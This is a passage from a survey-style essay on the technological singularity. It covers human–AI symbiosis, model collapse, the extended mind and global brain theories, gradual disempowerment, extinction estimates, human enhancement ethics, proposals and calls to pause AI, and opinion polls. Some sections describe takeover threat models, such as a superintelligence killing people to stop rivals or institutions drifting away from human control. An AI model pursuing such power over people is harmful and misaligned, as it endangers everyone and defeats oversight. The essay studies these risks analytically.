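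Veitas and Weinbaum call this process "intelligence expansion", a term that covers slow as well as explosive growth. They also think that when the loop changes the world faster than people can understand it, people act on outdated ideas and make the system less stable.

The loop also depends on the quality of the information that passes through it. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, either alone or with the option of getting one idea, or up to five, from GPT-4. Other people rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. Stories by writers who could get five ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, and the less creative writers gained most.

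Writers with access to AI ideas each did better, but their stories were also about a tenth more similar to one another. This matters for a symbiosis because groups reason well partly through their members' disagreements, as Levy argued. The writers all used the same model, however, and a choice of several very different models might preserve more variety.

A more serious problem can arise when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Suppose an unusual idea appears in one text in 1,000, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 contains the idea, in which case the new model never learns it. Even if every model reproduces ideas exactly as often as it saw them, the idea has an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. Common ideas are much less likely to vanish, so the texts become more alike.

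Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this "model collapse" in 2024 by training each version of a small language model on the previous version's output. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each round. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if developers added machine-made text to the human text instead of replacing it. These results give developers a good reason to keep human text.

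### The extended mind

Philosophers have long asked whether people and technology can form a single mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked readers to imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. To get to a museum in New York, Otto looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook and his mind extends beyond his head.

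In "The Extended Mind", Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. They do not think every tool would qualify. Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a close connection to a mind doesn't make something part of it.

A phone's address book meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. A chatbot meets them less well, because its answers can be wrong and a sensible user checks the important ones. If she stops checking, there is a stronger case for calling the chatbot part of her mind, but she does less of the thinking. Otto also wrote his notebook himself, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight without asking its users.

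The extended mind therefore strengthens Prescott's case for comparing machines with people who have their tools, but it doesn't show that people remain in control of those tools. Chalmers himself counted technologically extended minds as artificial in his later paper on the singularity.

### The global brain

Other writers apply the idea to everyone at once. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen defines the "global brain" as a metaphor for the intelligent network formed by people and the technologies that connect them. He finds three traditions behind it. One treats society or the planet as a living organism, another aims to build a universal network of knowledge, and the third expects a higher level of intelligence to emerge. Licklider imagined a modest version of the second, in which "thinking centers" would combine libraries with computers and connect to one another by cable.

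In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen uses the idea of a global brain to argue against Chalmers's account of the singularity. He argues that intelligence depends on constant, rich interaction with the outside world through senses and movement, so a closed computer system could not become superhumanly intelligent by improving itself. In his view, superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technology.

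Heylighen is right that a mind with no contact with the world would have trouble learning about it. But AI agents already use the internet and run programs, and engineers can give them cameras and robot arms. Heylighen's argument shows that machines need access to the world, but they need people only while people are their best way to get it.

*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a reply to a forecast of a benevolent global brain, accepts that such a future is plausible but finds no strong argument that it is likely. It contrasts this future with possible disasters in which individual AI systems become superintelligent and dominant before a global brain can develop.

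### When two partners become one organism

Biologists have a stricter test of whether partners form a new whole, which is whether natural selection acts on them as a unit. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) asks when a person and an AI device would meet that test. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are the result of an earlier merger of this kind, as they descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

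Selection can act on pairs only if the pairs differ, reproduce and pass on their characteristics. Inheritance is the difficult part, because the partners start out reproducing separately. Rainey proposes that outside conditions can hold the pairs together until they evolve their own ways of staying together.

He illustrates this with an experiment on red and green bacteria, which look yellow when mixed equally. Researchers put the mixture into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and started new ones with two samples from each of the rest. The green bacteria grew faster, so when the researchers chose the survivors at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest communities instead, both colours survived. The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate, but under this selection rule each colour lasted only in communities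 that contained the other.

For people, the rule might be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices to their child's. Pairs of one person and one device would then vary, reproduce and inherit traits. Rainey expects selection on these pairs to make people increasingly dependent on their devices, until the law is no longer necessary. He worries that governments or religious groups could alter what the devices pass on to steer people's behaviour.

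Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law but probably not of its evolutionary effects. At 25 years each, 35 human generations would take 875 years. People can learn to depend on AI much sooner, but that would not make each pair of person and AI a unit of selection.

Today's AI mostly fails the inheritance test too. Most users share a few models, which companies replace for everybody every few months, so a child's chatbot is no more like her parents' than like anyone else's. That could change if families began handing down personal AI systems with years of stored conversations.

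A global brain would not meet Rainey's conditions either, because there would be only one. It would have no rivals or offspring, so selection could not favour global brains that protected their parts. Animals evolved defences against cancer because animals without them left fewer descendants. A global brain would have no such history, so the people in it would have to build their own protections.

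### Intelligence explosions as social events

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who belong to a Google research team, also reject the picture of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone. They trace earlier leaps in intelligence to new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the economy, so the accounting system was, in practice, more intelligent than he was.

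They see AI as the next step in this series, because developers train language models on what people have written to one another. They also find a social element within single models. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues found that the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often resembled a debate between different points of view, and that strengthening this pattern improved accuracy on hard problems. Agents can now also make copies of themselves, divide a task among the copies and combine the results.

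Evans and colleagues therefore expect eight billion people to work alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Since nobody could supervise so many agents one by one, they want institutions with defined roles that stay the same whoever fills them, like the role of judge in a court. For example, a labour department's AI system might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, while a court's AI system checked the government's AI system.

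Evans and colleagues make a good case that the next intelligence explosion, if it comes, will involve many minds, but they don't show that many of those minds will be human. The debate inside a reasoning model involves no people, and a society of agents that copy themselves could also exist without them. With a trillion agents, people would make up less than 1% of the combined population. They write that humans "remain in the loop", but this is better read as a proposal for how to design the institutions than as a consequence of their theory.

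Good's argument also holds for a society of machines. If such a society designed better societies of machines, that would be an intelligence explosion in his sense, even if no single machine did all the designing.

### What would follow for a singularity

A symbiosis could delay a singularity, because any work that had to stay at human speed would limit how fast AI could improve. But this holds only if nobody can automate that work. If one company automated it, that company would pull ahead, and its competitors would have a strong reason to do the same.

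The singularity could instead happen to people and machines together. The improvements the combined system makes would have to speed up its next ones, and people would have to gain along with the machines, either by understanding much more themselves or by keeping enough influence to direct what the system does. Being part of the system isn't enough. The Sumerian scribe belonged to a very capable institution, but that didn't make him any cleverer or give him a say in how it used the grain.

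A close symbiosis might also make it meaningless to ask which side is ahead. Licklider expected human and machine contributions to blend so completely that they would often be hard to separate. The astrophysicist Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, thinks people and machines may coexist without either dominating. He regards the singularity as one of many such events in the history of the universe, along with the origins of life and language.

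Chaisson bases this on how much energy passes through each gram of a system, a figure that has risen from stars to animals to machines. He uses it to measure complexity and accepts that it doesn't measure intelligence, so it is little help in predicting who would lead whom. He also writes that most complex systems have died out, which makes coexistence seem less certain.

Comparing human and machine intelligence would lose its meaning only if people's contributions were actually inseparable from the machines', not just hard to tell apart in a finished report. Researchers can often check this by having each work alone. Even if the contributions were inseparable, only one sense of "singularity" would disappear. A fully merged system could still improve itself explosively, or change too fast for anyone to predict the result.

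Finally, the symbiosis could be a passing stage, as Licklider thought, if machines keep improving until people no longer add anything useful. This possibility has the clearest precedent, because it seems to have happened in chess within about twenty years of Kasparov's first match with a computer partner. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. In most human affairs, somebody still has to decide what counts as success, and people may want to keep making that decision however capable machines become.

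### What each side loses without the other

We can judge how stable the partnership is by imagining it without one of the partners. If every AI chatbot stopped working tomorrow, many people would work more slowly, but they managed without chatbots in 2021 and most could do so again. Losing all computers would be far worse, because hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on them. If people disappeared, AI systems would probably stop within weeks, as power stations failed and nobody replaced broken parts. At present, AI depends on people much more than the reverse, and Rainey makes the same point about people and their devices.

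The balance between people and machines could shift because people may lose skills they no longer practise and better robots could let machines maintain power stations and build chips. Machines need human information less in some areas than in others. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and a program can check a machine's mathematical proof without human help. Developers have no comparable way to check whether a novel is moving or a law is fair.

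Mutual dependence also offers little protection if one side finds a substitute. Farmers and horses once relied on each other, and the United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915. By 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them, it had about 3 million. The comparison is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own farms and vote, but those powers may depend partly on people being useful.

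### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any sudden breakthrough and without any AI system turning against them. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

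Each step could look sensible. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and the government comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead of wages. Ministers then have more reason to listen to those companies than to voters, while AI systems produce much of the news that voters see. These losses reinforce one another, because people who have lost economic power find it harder to regain it through politics. The symbiosis would become one-sided, with people still dependent on a system that could run without them.

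*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of one version, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. It suggests much of the response would have to come after AI is in use, and would involve managing how society adopts it and making sure people's needs are met.

If people owned the machines and lived on the profits, the income would prevent poverty, but they would keep their influence only if they could stop others from taking the income away. Norway shares the benefits of its oil income, which requires relatively few workers, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Several other oil states have used the money to avoid answering to their citizens.

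The institutions Evans and colleagues describe are another answer, since AI systems with different duties could check one another even if people were too slow to check them all. This would help only if people could still choose the systems' values and enforce the results. Kulveit and colleagues don't regard the outcome as inevitable either. They call for research, regulation and international coordination, and for ways to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's.

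*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption in gradual accounts of this kind that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. Progress depends on chip factories, electricity and investors, which all depend on a working society. If millions of people lost their incomes, companies would lose customers, and political unrest could make new data centres difficult to build. Progress might then stall before people had lost all their influence. But companies and governments could keep buying from one another, so the stall might come only after a great many people had lost their incomes.

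## Whether a singularity would be desirable

People who disagree about whether a singularity would be good often have different outcomes in mind. Machines could become far more intelligent than people, while people stay much as they are. People could become far more intelligent through biology or implants. Or people and machines could merge. Someone can consistently hope for one of these outcomes and dread another.

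All three could bring many of the same benefits. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood. Today about 4% die before the age of five, largely because people learned more about disease, farming and clean water. Greater intelligence of any kind could continue this progress, with cures for cancer, longer healthy lives, cheap energy and housing, and answers to scientific questions that nobody has yet thought to ask. But a machine whose discoveries no person could follow would do little for someone who wants to understand the universe.

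More intelligence would not solve every problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before superintelligence arrives.

### Machines far beyond people

The main objection to building such machines is that people could lose control of them and die. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Developers train an AI system instead of writing its goals line by line. Training sets billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, so nobody can be sure how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation. A system far more capable than people might kill them to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

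Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, so they are better read as signs of serious worry than as measurements of the risk.

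A 10% risk of human extinction means 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. The best argument against delaying superintelligence is that it could save lives sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent every death, a 13-year delay would lead to nearly 800 million deaths. But a delay could also save more lives than it lost. If three years of safety research halved the risk, the delay would lead to at most 180 million deaths and prevent an expected 400 million. These figures also leave out later generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

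The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, agrees that the risk of extinction is significant but gives two reasons to doubt that disaster is almost certain. Superintelligent machines might be worthy descendants who preserve much of what is valuable in humanity, and developers might be able to make them humble and cautious. The first possibility is little comfort to people who would die in the process, and it requires the machines to value roughly what we value. Humility would be a better safeguard, but Scher and colleagues doubt that developers would know how to instil it reliably.

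Even a friendly superintelligence would raise the question of whom it should be friendly to. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, points out that a factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who can't yet talk. A machine that cared about all sentient beings might therefore disapprove of much that people do. If its makers told it only to maximise happiness, it might replace all living things with matter that did nothing but feel bliss.

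### The reversal test

Making people more intelligent avoids some of these dangers, but many critics think it would still do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that some of this opposition is an irrational preference for the way things are. To check for this, they suggest that anyone who thinks it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, even safely, should ask whether making everyone less intelligent would also be bad. If both would be bad, today's level must be better than any slightly higher or lower one. That would be quite a coincidence, so critics need to explain it.

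A preference for the status quo certainly exists in other areas. In one study they cite, researchers offered electricity customers in California six combinations of price and reliability, and told them which one they already had. One group had a reliable supply, and the other had a cheaper, less reliable one. In the first group, 60.2% chose to keep their service and only 5.7% chose the other group's. In the second, 58.3% chose to keep theirs and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

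A critic could pass the test with a good explanation, such as that evolution might already have produced the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord reply that intelligence evolved under conditions that no longer apply. Larger brains needed more food when food was scarce, and larger heads made birth more dangerous before caesareans. A critic could also point to the work that change would require, such as rewriting the school curriculum, but schools would do that work once and the benefits would be permanent.

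Unknown risks are harder to dismiss. Bostrom and Ord answer that the benefits are unknown too. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as medicine, music or jokes.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a *double reversal test*. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent gene therapy to restore people to their old level. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back. But if that higher level is good, it is difficult to see why people should not have used the therapy to reach it even if there had been no poison.

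These are strong arguments for a modest, safe enhancement, which is all Bostrom and Ord set out to defend. They acknowledge that the reversal test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of intelligence is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best level. Someone can therefore consistently welcome a gain of 10 IQ points and oppose a thousandfold increase, which is the kind of change a singularity would involve.

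The test also gives only weak support to the case for superintelligent machines. A person who wants AI to become neither weaker nor stronger can easily explain why, since only stronger AI threatens to kill everyone.

### Losing what people value

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued against radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond anything humans can now do. He thinks that many experiences are valuable to us because of the kind of beings we are, and that we might lose them if we changed too much. Suppose a woman loves her weekly game of chess with her brother. If she became a thousand times more intelligent, chess might bore her as much as noughts and crosses does now, and she might find her brother boring too. She might find new pleasures, but that gives her little reason to want the change now.

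Bostrom and Ord's best reply is that children go through a similar change. A six-year-old who loves toy trains will probably lose interest in them and will think quite differently at thirty, but we don't consider it bad for her to grow up. The comparison works well for gradual changes that people can stop if they dislike the results, but less well for a sudden leap. The adults around a child already know that the life she is growing into is worth living, but nobody has experienced being a thousand times more intelligent.

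### Children as gifts, and their consent

In "The Case against Perfection" (2004), Michael Sandel argues that parents should accept their children as gifts rather than treat them as objects to design. He worries that choosing a child's traits would weaken parents' "openness to the unbidden". He also thinks many parents already push their children too hard by ordinary means. Bostrom and Ord concede that his view may pass the reversal test, since he wants parents to have less control than they have now.

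The strongest reply is that parents can accept a child and still try to improve her life. Most parents who pay for violin lessons would love their daughter just as much if she gave up the violin. Sandel's argument is also mainly about parents' attitudes, so it is a weaker objection to adults choosing to enhance themselves.

Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), objects that a child cannot consent to genes someone else has chosen. A teenager can't rebel against her genome as she can against her upbringing. However, no child consents to the genes she gets by chance either, and general intelligence is useful in almost any life she might choose, unlike a body her parents designed for basketball. This is a reasonable defence of safe changes, but the first children with dozens of edited genes would face serious risks that they could not refuse.

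### Unequal access

In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, Leroux and Larivée (2025) expect the richest people to get enhancement technology first, and see nothing to stop them from abusing everyone else. Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to this concern too. They ask whether, if it would be bad for the rich to become more intelligent, it would be good for them to suffer slight brain damage. They also point out that reading was once a privilege of the elite, and few people would say that nobody should have learned to read until everyone could. They suggest public health services could offer enhancement at an affordable price.

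Reading is an encouraging precedent, but it spread over centuries, and literate people could not use their literacy to rapidly become more literate. In an intelligence explosion, the first group to be enhanced could use its advantage to develop the next enhancement, and might be far ahead before a health service had approved the first one. Unequal access is therefore a much stronger objection to a singularity than to a pill that adds a few IQ points.

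### Greater power without better motives

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warn that more intelligent people would not necessarily be kinder. In a 2008 paper and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good, and that scientific progress gives more people the means of mass killing. They want research into moral enhancement, which would strengthen traits such as altruism and a sense of justice.

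Enhancing human intelligence could make mass harm more likely even if nobody's motives changed. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million, or 800 people worldwide, would release a deadly virus if they could. If one person in 10,000 has the ability, and ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number who have both is 0.08. If enhancement gives the ability to one person in 100, the expected number rises a hundredfold, to 8.

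Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed methods of enhancement, starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He thinks extra intelligence helps people do good more than harm, because good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Curing a patient, for example, takes far more knowledge than cutting him open. He adds that wisdom and good judgement are also difficult mental tasks, so more capable people might be better at them too.

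Either view could be right, depending on the danger. Extra intelligence may help a great deal with cancer, where people mainly lack ideas. It may help less against deliberate attacks, because defenders have to stop every one. More intelligent defenders might develop vaccines faster, but they would need to have them ready before the attack. Moral enhancement would be a better answer if it worked, but no known drug reliably makes people more just, and people who might release a virus are unlikely to volunteer to take one.

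### Merging with machines

Kurzweil thinks that merging with machines would continue human development. In a short statement for the website Edge, he describes humans as a species that has always changed through culture and technology, and calls the wish to leave people as they are "a misplaced fond remembrance". This is a good answer to the objection that merging would be unnatural, since glasses and writing are not natural either. But a long history of such changes does not prove that the next one would be good.

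*Resisting Reduction* (Ito, 2017) cites Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, who wrote that a person can believe in progress as a fact without believing in it as an ethical principle. Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, considers belief in the singularity a new religion among people who have become rich and powerful by solving problems with computers. He thinks they wrongly assume that computers can simulate, and so control, the whole world. In his view, problems such as climate change and poverty come from complex systems that include the people trying to fix them, and often result from earlier solutions.

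The strongest reply to Ito's warning is that a superintelligence would only have to understand climate or disease somewhat better than people do. It could do this without simulating the whole world, just as a weather forecast can be useful without predicting every gust of wind. The warning is more convincing as an objection to what some people would do with a singularity. Even with a very good computer, a government that believed it could calculate the best life for everyone might do a lot of damage.

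Ito accepts some close links between people and machines. He prefers "extended intelligence", in which people and machines form a larger system, and he would judge that system by its health and resilience instead of its power. Many people who dislike Kurzweil's merger might accept this version, although they could still gradually lose influence as machines took over more of the work.

### Enhancing people first

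In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book's website proposes, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, that people could enhance themselves first and let the enhanced people work out how to build superintelligence safely. The proposal depends on five premises:

1. It is possible to align a superintelligence (to give it goals that are safe for people), but today's researchers are not up to it.
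2. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann could do it.
3. Enhancement can produce such people.
4. They would keep ordinary human motives.
5. Everyone else can hold back AI development until they have finished.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold. They hope that enhanced researchers would be much better at noticing when a clever idea was wrong. This matters because a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it. But very intelligent people can also be very good at defending their mistakes, and no one knows whether people somewhat more intelligent than Einstein would still have this problem.

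No existing enhancement method comes close to meeting the third premise. The fourth is more plausible, since enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a harsher criticism in its title. A voluntary programme would differ greatly from the forced sterilisations of the twentieth century, but someone would still have to decide which kinds of people the world needed more of.

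The last premise is the most demanding. Enhanced children would first have to grow up and might then need decades to solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, so they want to shut down those companies' frontier work first.

Holding AI back for that long would also give ordinary researchers several decades to work on alignment. Enhancement would be necessary only if the problem remained too hard for them.

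Enhanced people might also join the AI companies and speed up AI development. Benson-Tilsen replies that more intelligent researchers would see the danger and stop, and that a world with many more geniuses would need AI less. The second reply is reasonable, but the way some people behave now counts against the first. Hubinger thinks AI could kill everyone and works at Anthropic anyway. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the AI race because it would happen without him. People can understand a danger and still contribute to it if they expect someone else to go ahead.

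### What holding AI back would require

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how governments could hold AI back. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The coalition would track AI chips, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

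They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps two years.

The coalition would also have to restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think these restrictions are necessary and could be fairly narrow, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

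Such powers could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that without them, a handful of people might control a superintelligence, which would be worse. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but otherwise governments would gain nothing from the surveillance. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that secret projects could defeat the agreement and that the political will for it does not exist.

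### Calls to slow down or stop

On 22 October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

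The signatories don't all interpret the call for a prohibition the same way. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The wording fits both readings because a conditional ban could last two years or forever. The signatories also don't have to agree on whether a safe superintelligence would be desirable. Bengio thinks advanced AI could help solve major global problems, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

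In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for slower AI development rather than a ban. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk agreed that it was time to pace development. An open letter that year, "Pacing the Frontier", addressed the same subject.

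Politicians have responded differently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI until a new American regulator had set rules. President Trump rejected a ban because he wants the United States to lead the AI race. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he has called the warnings a "hoax" and said that technology leaders had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach and announced talks with leading AI companies.

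### Public opinion

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll of October 2026, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Support for stronger measures depends on the question:

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable |
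| Data for Progress, likely US voters, September 2026 | 68% supported the Sanders–Casar bill; 25% opposed it |
| Public First for Politico, United States, September 2026 | 48% wanted a pause in AI development; 31% wanted it to continue |
| Public First for Politico, six countries including the United States, September 2026 | 45% to 51% wanted a pause; 31% to 40% wanted to continue |

The American results for September differ by 20 percentage points. Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill that would pause AI only until rules were in place, while Public First asked adults about a pause in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the network's own poll from that month, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

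Campaigners can also read too much into a poll. A Future of Life Institute poll found that only 5% of Americans supported unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% may include people who want AI companies to build superintelligence while following safety rules.

Fear of extinction is common, though its extent is hard to measure. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, only 33% called extinction a high risk, but people can be concerned about a risk without thinking it is high. In the same poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but half thought it was good for them personally.

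These results are about machines, so they don't show how people would feel about a singularity in which humans became far more intelligent. In earlier surveys, 13% to 28% of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence, which suggests that many people would be uneasy about such a singularity too.
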